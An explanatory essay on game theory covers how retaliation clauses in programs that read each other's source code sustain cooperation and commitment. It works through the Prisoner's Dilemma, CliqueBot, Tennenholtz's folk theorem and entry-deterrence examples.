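# Retaliation between programs that can read each other's source code

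## How does retaliation deter in repeated games, and what changes when programs read each other?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The programs read one another's source code, and each then picks an action in an ordinary one-round game, called the base game. A program can contain a threat, which is an instruction to take a damaging action if the other program lacks some property. Such threats can let two self-interested players cooperate in a single encounter where both would cheat if they chose their actions directly. A similar mechanism appears in the older theory of repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly and a player who cheats now can expect retaliation later. Most of the vocabulary comes from that theory.

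### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard example in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent, which helps the other suspect, or confess and blame him. Silence counts as cooperating and confession as defecting. The payoffs below are for the player who chooses the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
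|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore better by one point whatever the other player does, which means it strictly dominates cooperation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The same holds for the other player, so both defect and earn 0, although they would each have earned 2 by cooperating.

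Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain a point by switching to defection.

In this game, a player who faces a defector can always defect too and get 0; only a player who keeps cooperating gets −1. Zero is thus the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Sometimes a punishment must randomize over actions to push a player down that far. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives an example in which Column has two actions and Row has three. If Row knows which action Column will take, Row has a reply worth 1. If Column tosses a fair coin between the two actions, both of those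 replies average −0.5, and Row does best with the third action, which is always worth 0.

### Deterrence by a later round

In a repeated game, the two players meet round after round, with no fixed end. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives two reasons why a point in the next round is worth less than a point now: people care less about later payoffs, and there may be no next round. The discount factor, written δ, combines both reasons into a number between 0 and 1, which is how much one point in the next round is worth now.

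Suppose one player adopts the grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. The other player can cooperate throughout and collect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

Or the other player can defect at once. That brings in 3 points, after which the best reply to permanent defection is more defection, worth 0 in every round, so the total stays at 3. Cooperation pays at least as well if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which comes to

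δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a cheat gains over cooperation in the round of the offence, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from exploiting someone and from mutual defection. With δ at 1/2, lasting cooperation is worth 4, more than the 3 from cheating. With δ at 1/4, it is worth only about 2.67, so the threat no longer deters cheating. Delaying the defection does not help the cheat, because the future looks the same from every round. The threat does weaken when future dealings are in doubt. In Axelrod's commercial example, even a manufacturer's best customers find reasons not to pay once it starts to fail.

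Tit-for-tat is milder than the grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it answers one defection with one defection and cooperates again once the other player has. Defecting for ever against it earns 3 once and then nothing, as it does against the grim trigger. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, worth (3 − δ)/(1 − δ²) in all. Both plans stop beating cooperation once δ reaches 1/3. Because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move, Axelrod could show that if neither plan beats cooperation, no other plan will. The two thresholds are equal only because of the payoffs used here. With Axelrod's own payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), perpetual defection stops beating cooperation at 1/2, but alternation only at 2/3, so tit-for-tat deters only players who are more patient than the grim trigger requires.

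Retaliation can deter only if there may be a next round. Suppose both players know that they will meet exactly twenty times. Both defect in the twentieth round, whatever happened before, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since defection in round twenty is certain, it cannot serve as a penalty for defecting in round nineteen, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An uncertain ending helps only if the players know of no last possible round. Rasmusen notes that a constant chance of stopping works like discounting, whereas a game that must stop by some date is still open to the same backward reasoning.

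Rasmusen shows that the threat of retaliation still fails if both players simultaneously commit at the outset to a strategy for all twenty rounds. The only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Whatever the other player has committed to, a player gains by changing their own final move from cooperation to defection, because a strategy that reacts only to past moves can't punish a defection in the last round.

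The idea that a good strategy must be ready to retaliate became popular largely through the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Fourteen programs and a random rule played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the first tournament, and the second drew sixty-two entries. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod found that successful rules tended to have "provocability", the readiness to answer an "uncalled for" defection with a defection. A more forgiving rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came twenty-fourth in the second. Two entries there exploited rules that were slow to retaliate, though neither did well overall. TESTER defected on the first move, backed down if the other side ever retaliated, and otherwise settled into defecting every other move, so it never defected twice in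 a row. TRANQUILIZER cooperated for a dozen or two moves before trying a defection. Axelrod also proved that a rule that never defects first can resist invasion by other rules only if the other player's very first defection has some chance of provoking one in return. Otherwise, an intruder could defect on just that move and score higher. Axelrod did not specify exactly what makes a defection uncalled for.

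### Reading instead of waiting

Retaliation seems to have no place in a one-round game, because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, argue that the problem is the form of the choice, since each prisoner has to commit to cooperating or defecting when each would like a commitment that depends on the other's. Axelrod deliberately designed his tournaments so that players could not make enforceable threats or be sure what the other would do on a given move. A program game makes threats enforceable by running whatever program each player submits, and it comes close to providing that certainty by giving each program the other's source code.

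Preston McAfee worked out this idea in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's as the paper was about to go to print. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in 1998, following Howard's version, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the equilibrium. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with the general concept of a program game. Tennenholtz had a practical setting in mind, in which two programmers each use a program to decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both do, but each would rather be the one who doesn't. Each program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, an idea Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann.

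In a two-player program game, player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂, neither knowing what the other has submitted. A computer runs each program with the other's text as input, producing the actions p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and the base game determines each player's payoff from those actions. If a program outputs a lottery over actions, the players receive their expected payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. Every program must also yield an action. Tennenholtz ensures this with a programming language that has no loops; Oesterheld also allows a default action, such as defection, for a program that never halts.

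Defection still dominates cooperation in the base game, but dominance holds the other player's action fixed. A player who submits a different program gives the other program different source code to read, so the other program may act differently.

Howard points out that if two programs each run the other to decide how to respond, neither finishes, because each simulates the other simulating it. All four authors use a program that avoids this by comparing its source code with the opponent's instead of running it. Howard called this program MIRROR, Oesterheld calls it "Cooperate with Copies", and another common name is CliqueBot.

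```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

A program can contain its own complete text and compare it with another program's. Howard printed a working example in BASIC. It consists of eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a line to mark the end. One set of stored lines is enough to check both halves of the text the program receives, because the program goes through them twice, comparing them with the first half as they are and with the second half after putting the word DATA in front.

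When CliqueBot plays a copy of itself, it finds that the two program texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. Now suppose player 2 sticks with CliqueBot and player 1 considers submitting a different program.

| Player 1 submits | Player 1's program plays | CliqueBot plays | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperate | cooperate | 2 |
| A program that always defects | defect | defect | 0 |
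| A program that always cooperates | cooperate | defect | −1 |
| A program that tosses a fair coin | either, with equal chance | defect | −0.5 |
| CliqueBot with one extra space | defect | defect | 0 |

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Against a defector, player 1 gets 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating and something in between by mixing the two. Every deviation therefore lowers player 1's payoff by at least two points in the game's only round. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves this for any payoffs with the Prisoner's Dilemma ordering and extends the method to other games.

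Howard offered the self-recognising program as a model to clarify a puzzling argument that Rapoport had once discussed for human players: if two people reason identically, whatever one decides the other will decide too, so each should decide to cooperate. In the program, cooperation depends on more than likeness. The last line keeps the other player from switching to a different program, because it makes the program defect against anything that isn't a copy of itself. If "defect" in that line were changed to "cooperate", the program would cooperate with everybody. Two copies would still get 2 each, but either player could then switch to a program that always defects and collect 3.

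That last line and the condition that leads to it form a retaliation clause, the part of a program that determines when and how it punishes. The trigger is the property of the other program that sets off the punishment, and the sanction is the action or lottery that follows. CliqueBot's trigger is any difference between the two programs' texts, and its sanction is defection. Axelrod's term "provocable" can be adapted to this setting to describe a program that has a retaliation clause.

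One objection to this construction is that two players with the same program are really one player, so no dilemma remains. Howard replies that the comparison could cover only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the programs could differ in everything else. The payoffs also stay separate, because each player would still prefer to be the one who gets 3.

A more serious limitation is that reading makes cooperation possible without making it inevitable. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 0 against either of them. A mixed population favours the provocable program, though. Howard imagined a tournament in which every player meets every other exactly once, masked, so that a program can recognise a type of opponent but never an individual. Take five CliqueBots and five constant defectors. With the payoffs used here each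 CliqueBot earns 2 from each of its four fellows and nothing from the rest, 8 points in all, while each defector earns 0. (Howard's own payoffs, which give 1 for mutual defection, make it 13 to 9.)

### What the threat has lost

Unlike the grim trigger, CliqueBot doesn't rely on future rounds to deter cheating. A player who cheats against the grim trigger gains 3 points immediately and loses points later, so deterrence depends on how much the player values later rounds, and δ must be at least 1/3. CliqueBot punishes a deviation in the same round, so the player never gets the 3 points. It therefore needs no minimum δ, and it deters players who care nothing for the future as easily as anyone else.

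There are also no past moves to observe. Axelrod's entrants were computer programs too, but they could use only the record of past moves. One of them, by J. Graaskamp, tried to recognise its own twin, and according to Howard it needed the first 56 moves to do so. CliqueBot does this by comparing its source code with the other program's before either has moved. It responds to the other program's text instead of its conduct, which can go badly wrong, since CliqueBot defects even against the program that always cooperates.

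In a repeated game, a wronged player must decide in the next round whether to punish, so the other player may doubt the threat. The owner of a CliqueBot makes that decision when submitting the program, before knowing whether there will be anything to punish. The program then compares its source code with the other program's, cooperating if they match and defecting if they don't. The threat can deter the other player only while they are still writing their own program. They can't see the CliqueBot at that point, so they have to expect that their opponent's program will contain the punishment clause.

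## How can a threat that is never carried out sustain cooperation?

Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, just as two unconditional cooperators would, and each player gets 2. But only the CliqueBots form an equilibrium, because a player can exploit an unconditional cooperator by switching to a program that always defects. A CliqueBot would defect against that program, and this threat deters the switch even though it is never carried out when both players use CliqueBot.

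### One entry in a table

A program's response function is a table that lists every program it might face and the action it would play against each. If player 1 submits p₁ and player 2 submits p₂, player 1 receives u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game. The pair is a program equilibrium if, for every other program q that player 1 could submit,

u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)),

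and the same holds for player 2. The left side uses a single entry of player 2's table, p₂(p₁), and that is the only one the computer ever executes. The right side runs through all the others. A retaliation clause fills in those other entries, and they have their effect while player 1 is still comparing programs.

The other entries can deter only if they differ between programs that behave differently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each program gets only partial information about the other. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but plays any action they choose. When both players have undetectable deviations and each submits a single program, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the base game,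 which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Black-box testing allows such deviations. If player 2's program has only the results of running player 1's program on certain test inputs, player 1 can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others.

Not every program needs a retaliation clause, however. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs play against one another and, with the payoffs used here, listed the equilibria when each player picks one of the eight, possibly at random. In every equilibrium where mutual cooperation is certain, each player picks DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. DupocBot defects unless it finds, within a length limit, a proof that the other program cooperates with it.

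Their table of outcomes shows where the 1/9 comes from. Suppose a player submits an unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3, a program called TitForTatBot with probability 2/9, and DupocBot with probability 1/9. A constant defector gets 3 from the unconditional cooperator and 0 from the other two, which averages 2, no more than cooperation brings. Another program, OBot, gets 2 from the unconditional cooperator, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot, which also averages 2. If the probability of DupocBot were any lower, at least one of these two programs would average more than 2. So two-thirds of the submissions can cooperate unconditionally, provided that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

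### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a much more general result. For repeated games, the folk theorem says roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational, meaning that every player gets at least the minimax payoff. (Game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it, hence the name.) Tennenholtz proved a counterpart for program games, which the players play only once. With two players, a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

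- the players can produce it by each choosing an action, or a lottery over actions, independently of the other;
- it gives each player at least the minimax payoff.

To prove that these conditions are enough, take any agreed pair of strategies σ₁ and σ₂ that gives player 1 at least the minimax payoff v₁ and player 2 at least v₂. Let m₂ be a strategy with which player 2 can hold player 1 down to v₁, and let m₁ be player 1's counterpart. Both players submit the same text:

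```
if other_program == this_program:
    if I act for player 1: play σ₁
    if I act for player 2: play σ₂
else:
    if I act for player 1: play m₁
    if I act for player 2: play m₂
```

Each program can look up which player it acts for, so players with different roles in the agreement can still submit identical texts. When they do, the comparison succeeds, the programs play σ₁ and σ₂, and the players get the agreed payoffs.

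Suppose player 1 submits a different program. The comparison fails, so player 2's program plays m₂. Player 1's new program must still end in some action or lottery, and by the definition of m₂, none of these gives player 1 more than v₁. Reading m₂ in player 2's program doesn't help, because v₁ is already the payoff from player 1's best response to m₂. The agreement gives player 1 at least v₁, so player 1 gains nothing by switching. The same argument applies to player 2, which completes this half of the proof.

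The other half shows that no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 1 has a lottery over actions that is worth at least v₁ whatever player 2 does. A program that ignores its input and plays this lottery therefore gets at least v₁ against any opponent. If an equilibrium gave player 1 less, player 1 would switch to that program. Equilibrium payoffs must also be ones that independent lotteries can produce, since each program runs its own.

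Tennenholtz proves the theorem for any number of players, using a longer program that also specifies how each player punishes each of the others. The proof uses the most severe punishment available, but a milder one would be enough wherever the agreement gives a player much more than the minimax payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows other equilibrium outcomes besides mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q, and any agreement that leaves both at 0 or above is an equilibrium outcome. The retaliation clause enforces whichever of these agreements the shared text contains, even an unfair one. Player 1 might always cooperate while player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. If player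 2 cooperates only a third of the time, player 1 gets exactly 0 and player 2 gets 2⅔. Player 1 gains nothing from this arrangement but can't do better by leaving it.

The players also have to arrive at the same text. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) compare a similar problem to a real estate office that stocks many contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two doing this without talking first, but think it fairly likely if the two can talk, even if nothing they say is binding.

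### Why patience drops out

In a repeated game, a player who cheats on an agreement first collects M, the most that anyone can get in one round while the other player still keeps to the agreement. After that the player gets the minimax payoff v in every round. If the agreement is worth u per round, cheating doesn't pay as long as

u ≥ (1 − δ)M + δv, or equivalently δ ≥ (M − u)/(M − v).

For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, u = 2, M = 3 and v = 0, which gives the grim trigger's threshold of 1/3. A player whose agreed payoff is close to the minimax payoff has little to lose from punishment, so δ must be close to 1.

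In a program game, the punishment comes in the same round as the offence, so M drops out of the condition, leaving u ≥ v. The condition for repeated games also reduces to u ≥ v when δ equals 1. A program game can therefore sustain in one round outcomes that repeated play can sustain only if the players are extremely patient.

Reading source code also exposes a form of cheating that is hard to detect from moves alone. Suppose the agreement requires player 2 to cooperate with probability one half. In a repeated game, player 1 sees only the individual moves, and a run of defections could be bad luck. In a program game, player 1 can read the probability in player 2's source code.

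A version of the patience condition applies when programs run each other instead of comparing texts. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until the ε case comes up and the chain ends. A program that always defects against this one gets cooperation with probability ε, so it earns 3ε on average. This is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. Equivalently, 1 − ε must be at least 1/3, which is the grim trigger's threshold with 1 − ε in place of δ.

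The match follows from the structure of these programs, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treat as playing out a repeated game in simulation, with 1 − ε as the discount factor. In an ordinary repeated game, the discount factor depends on how patient the players are. Here the programmer can raise it by choosing a smaller ε, although the programs then take longer to run.

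### Responding to the device and not to its action

A lawyer or a newspaper advertisement can commit a player much as a program can. Kalai and colleagues call these commitment devices. In their model, each player chooses a device, which selects an action for that player in response to the opponent's device. Their only requirement is that a device must respond to the other device itself, not to the action it selects.

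When two parties each make a commitment that depends on what the other does, there may be no outcome that satisfies both commitments, or more than one. For example, two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player commits to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both.

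The problem disappears if each advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule that applies to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and both rules subtract $50 from the competitor's posted price, both sell at $450. This result is definite, though it may not be what either shop wanted. CliqueBot also avoids the problem, because it compares the programs' texts without predicting what the other program will do.

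Laws and contracts can refer to each other in this way too. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts out-of-state residents from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. The home state's exemption must be conditional in the same way, because Pennsylvania would have no reason to reciprocate an unconditional one. The definition of "reciprocal" therefore refers to itself. Peters and Szentes make this precise by assigning a number to every possible contract text and letting each contract be an arithmetical function of the other's number. Every pair of contracts then has a definite outcome, and they too obtain a folk theorem, provided the players have no private information.

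Players can condition on each other's actions if the rules of the game specify what happens when those conditions don't determine an outcome. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), players submit conditional strategies such as "I go on vacation if you go", and everyone gets the worst payoff in the game if the strategies don't single out an outcome. This also yields a folk theorem for two players, but some of the deterrence comes from the rules of the game rather than from the players' threats. With four or more players, the penalty can sustain any outcome, because players can choose strategies that fail to single out an outcome whenever one player deviates alone.

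Kalai and colleagues also want commitment to be voluntary. Each player must be able to play the original game without a device, and in that case the opponent's device must not be able to tell which action the player has chosen. They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Either spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used here, the spouse who chooses the row gets:

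| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperative | No lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, cooperative | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| No lawyer, aggressive | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column, and strictly better in the first, so it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire one. In the third column, the flexible lawyer takes advantage of a cooperative spouse who has no lawyer, because the lawyer can't tell this spouse from an aggressive one. If flexible lawyers cooperated with everyone who came alone, a spouse could come alone, be aggressive and get 3, so nobody would hire a flexible lawyer to get 2. The option not to commit therefore doesn't undermine the equilibrium, as long as the threat also applies to spouses who come without a lawyer.

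All of this requires devices that the other side can inspect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical to make players reveal their commitments or their models' source code.

### Sharing a prize that only one can have

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that independent lotteries can produce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here this costs nothing, because independent lotteries already yield every average of the four outcomes. In other games it costs a lot. Kalai and colleagues use a game they call fight-or-relinquish, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

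| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so both fight and get 2, which is also the minimax payoff. The best equal split is 5 each, and the only way to get it is to end up in the top right cell half the time and the bottom left cell the other half. In a repeated game the players could take turns. In a single round they can't, and independent lotteries are a poor substitute. If each player fights with probability p, each gets

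2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p².

This is largest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3⅛. The players lose the rest because they can't coordinate. They both fight with probability 25/64, and they both relinquish and get nothing with probability 9/64.

A shared coin would coordinate the players, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose a referee tosses a coin and tells the loser to relinquish. The loser gets 0 by obeying and 2 by fighting, so it fights. To reach 5 each, the players need both a shared coin and a threat against anyone who disobeys it.

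Kalai and colleagues supply both without a referee, using a jointly controlled lottery. Each player submits a device containing a description of the joint lottery the players want, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to pick the outcome. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fallback action. For an equal split, the players could describe a lottery in which player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes when the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If player 1 submits 0.7 and player 2 submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3, and player 1 wins the 10.

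In equilibrium, each player draws their number at random, with all values equally likely. Player 2 would have won by submitting 0.9, which gives a result of 0.6, but could not have known that when choosing. As long as player 1's number is random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever player 2 submits. The same is true with the roles reversed, so neither player can change the odds of the lottery. A player who submits a different description triggers the other's fallback action, fighting, and gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

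The same construction works for any finite two-player game if the players draw their fallback actions from their minimax strategies. This gives the commitment folk theorem, under which a single collection of voluntary devices can sustain every individually rational payoff, including those that require a joint lottery. The exact theorem needs infinitely many devices for almost every game, because the lottery probabilities can take any value. For any fixed n, a finite set is enough for all lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n.

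Even odds require only two numbers. Kalai and colleagues imagine a couple in a custody dispute who sign the same contract and each seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. One parent gets custody if the numbers match, and the other does if they differ. Instead of using envelopes, each parent could openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under current cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can tell which, but the parent who built the number can later show it by revealing the factors.

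*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) applies the idea to actual programs. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program's text, and each program combines the two strings to look up the pair of actions. A program that read the other's string and then chose a favourable one for itself would need different instructions, and the other program would detect the difference and punish it.

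### When the opponent can read the sanction

Random punishments are a problem for players whose devices can be read. In fight-or-relinquish the punisher simply fights, but in some games a predictable punishment is too weak. Kalai and colleagues show this with a variant in which there are two styles of fighting. One player, the copier, does better when the styles match, and the other, the trend-setter, does better when they differ. The trend-setter's payoff comes first:

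| | Style A | Style B | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Style B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the trend-setter wants to punish the copier. If the copier knows the trend-setter's style, it matches it and gets 3. If the trend-setter chooses a style by coin toss, the copier averages 2, which is the minimax payoff. But the devices of Kalai and colleagues can't toss coins, since each gives a definite action in response to each opposing device. Tossing the coin beforehand, to choose between submitting a device that punishes with style A and one that punishes with style B, wouldn't help. The copier's device would read the submitted device and match its style, so the copier would still get 3.

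This wouldn't give the copier a reason to break an equal split, because 3 is less than 5, but it would if the agreement gave the copier the prize only a quarter of the time. That agreement is worth 2.5 to the copier on average, which is more than the minimax payoff but less than the 3 it could get by deviating and reading the sanction.

Tennenholtz's programs avoid the difficulty because they can output a lottery. By reading the source code, the other program can learn that the punisher will choose each style with probability 1/2, but not which one it will choose, because the draw takes place after both programs have finished reading. This requires a machine that can randomise at that point. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be less demanding for players to randomise in their own heads before they choose a device.

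Their own remedy is to limit what devices can respond to. The punisher draws the fallback action in advance, as before, but no device in their collection can base its action on the other's fallback action. The copier then has to choose a style without knowing the trend-setter's, and averages 2. They also mention a less restrictive remedy, allowing devices that read the fallback action but choosing a device that punishes any opponent who uses one.

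In Fortnow's model, the punisher can read the deviator's choice. The programs can't randomise, and a program that never finishes earns its owner nothing. When a program finds that the other's text is not the agreed one, it runs the other program to find out its action, then plays the response that hurts the other player most. A copier who deviates and fights in style A meets style B, and one who fights in style B meets style A, for a payoff of 1 either way. The same deviation yields 3 when the deviator can read the punisher's choice, 2 when neither can read the other's, and 1 when the punisher can read the deviator's. Fortnow's programs can therefore sustain agreements that leave a player below the usual minimax payoff. Payoffs in the model shrink slightly with every step of computation, and the result holds only if this reduction is small enough.

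A punishment that depends on the deviator's actual move can work even where no fixed punishment would. In Fortnow's example, two players each name a whole number. The higher number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. The game has no Nash equilibrium, since either player could always gain by going higher. Punishing with a number or a lottery written in advance doesn't help, because a deviator can read it and name a number large enough to win almost certainly. Each of Fortnow's programs instead outputs 1 if the other program is its agreed counterpart, and otherwise runs the other program and adds 1 to its output. Both players therefore name 1 and receive $50 each, minus a small deduction for computing time.

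## Why would a program carry out a threat that hurts its owner?

CliqueBot's punishment doesn't hurt its owner, because defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But many threats, such as a price war or a nuclear counterstrike, would hurt the side that carries them out as well as the target, so the target may doubt them. There are two separate reasons to believe such a threat. The first is that the threatener will want to carry it out when the time comes, which is the idea behind subgame perfection, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. The second is that nobody, including the threatener, will be able to stop it. Thomas Schelling developed this idea, called commitment, in the 1950s, and it is how threats in programs work.

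### An empty threat

A firm is thinking of entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each firm 2, or fight a price war, which gives each −1. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Incumbent accommodates any entry | Incumbent fights any entry |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
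| Stay out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

In ordinary play, the entrant moves first and the incumbent responds. The incumbent would like to keep the entrant out by threatening a price war. But once the entrant is in, fighting brings the incumbent −1 and accommodating brings 2, so a rational incumbent accommodates. The entrant can predict this, so it enters.

Staying out is nonetheless the entrant's part of a Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight. Given that plan, the entrant gets 0 by staying out and −1 by entering. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 4 whatever it planned, so planning to fight doesn't lower its payoff. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including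 those that play never reaches. After entry, the incumbent gets 2 by not fighting and −1 by fighting, so the plan to fight is not an equilibrium of that subgame. Selten explains in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that he introduced the concept to exclude this kind of behaviour in unreached subgames.

### A program game has no subgames

Now let both firms submit programs. The incumbent's program consists of the single instruction to fight any entry. The entrant submits this:

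```
if other_program == "fight":
    stay out
else:
    enter
```

The entrant gets 0 and could not get more with any other program against an incumbent that always fights. The incumbent gets 4. If the incumbent submitted any other text, the entrant's program would enter, and the incumbent would get at most 2. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, and the threat that was empty in ordinary play now keeps the entrant out.

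Subgame perfection can't eliminate this equilibrium. Each firm submits its program without seeing the other's, then the computer runs the programs and neither firm makes another decision. Since the incumbent never has to choose a response after the entrant is in, the only subgame is the whole program game, and every Nash equilibrium of it is subgame perfect. Rasmusen says much the same about repeated games, where letting players commit at the outset to a strategy for the whole game amounts to allowing equilibria that aren't perfect.

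The threat is also suspect in the ordinary game because planning to fight never does better than planning to accommodate, and does worse if the entrant comes in. This changes when the entrant's program reads the incumbent's. Against the entrant's program above, an instruction to fight earns the incumbent 4, while an instruction to accommodate earns it 2.

Bastianello and Ismail trace the idea to Schelling's 1956 article on bargaining. Schelling argued that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat, and that the player making it has to commit to a conditional choice. It would be pointless for an incumbent firm to commit to a price war that takes place whether or not anyone enters the market. In the usual story behind subgame perfection, as *A Paradox of Sequential Rationality* tells it, the target dismisses the threat as a bluff because a rational player would never carry it out. That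 reply doesn't work against a player who is already committed, because that player has no choice left to make.

### The entrant can commit too

Suppose the entrant submits a program that always enters, regardless of what the incumbent's program contains. The incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it submits a program that accommodates. The entrant gets 2, the most it can get in this game, and has no reason to switch programs, so this is also a program equilibrium. The entrant benefits from submitting a program that doesn't read the incumbent's code, because an instruction to fight can't change what that program does.

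Other equilibria lie between these two. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, an agreement can be an equilibrium if it gives each firm at least its minimax payoff, which is 0 for the entrant and 2 for the incumbent. If the entrant enters with probability p and the incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 2p and the incumbent gets 4 − 2p, so entering half the time gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 3. To enforce this agreement, the incumbent's program fights any entrant whose program lacks the agreed text, and the entrant's program always enters against an incumbent whose program lacks it.

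Who gives way therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to submit, not on the ability to make binding threats, and those expectations can be wrong. If the incumbent submits "fight", expecting the entrant's program to read it, and the entrant submits "enter", expecting accommodation, the computer runs both programs and each firm loses a point.

### In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise needs binding

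If the owner of a CliqueBot could step in after the comparison and choose the action by hand, they would defect when the texts differ, exactly as the program does. They would also want to defect when the texts match and the other program is about to cooperate, because they would get 3 instead of 2. The owner therefore needs to be bound only to the promise of cooperation, since they would carry out the sanction anyway. In the entry game, the incumbent is happy to leave a firm alone if it stays out, so it needs to be bound only to its threat, which goes against its interests to carry out.

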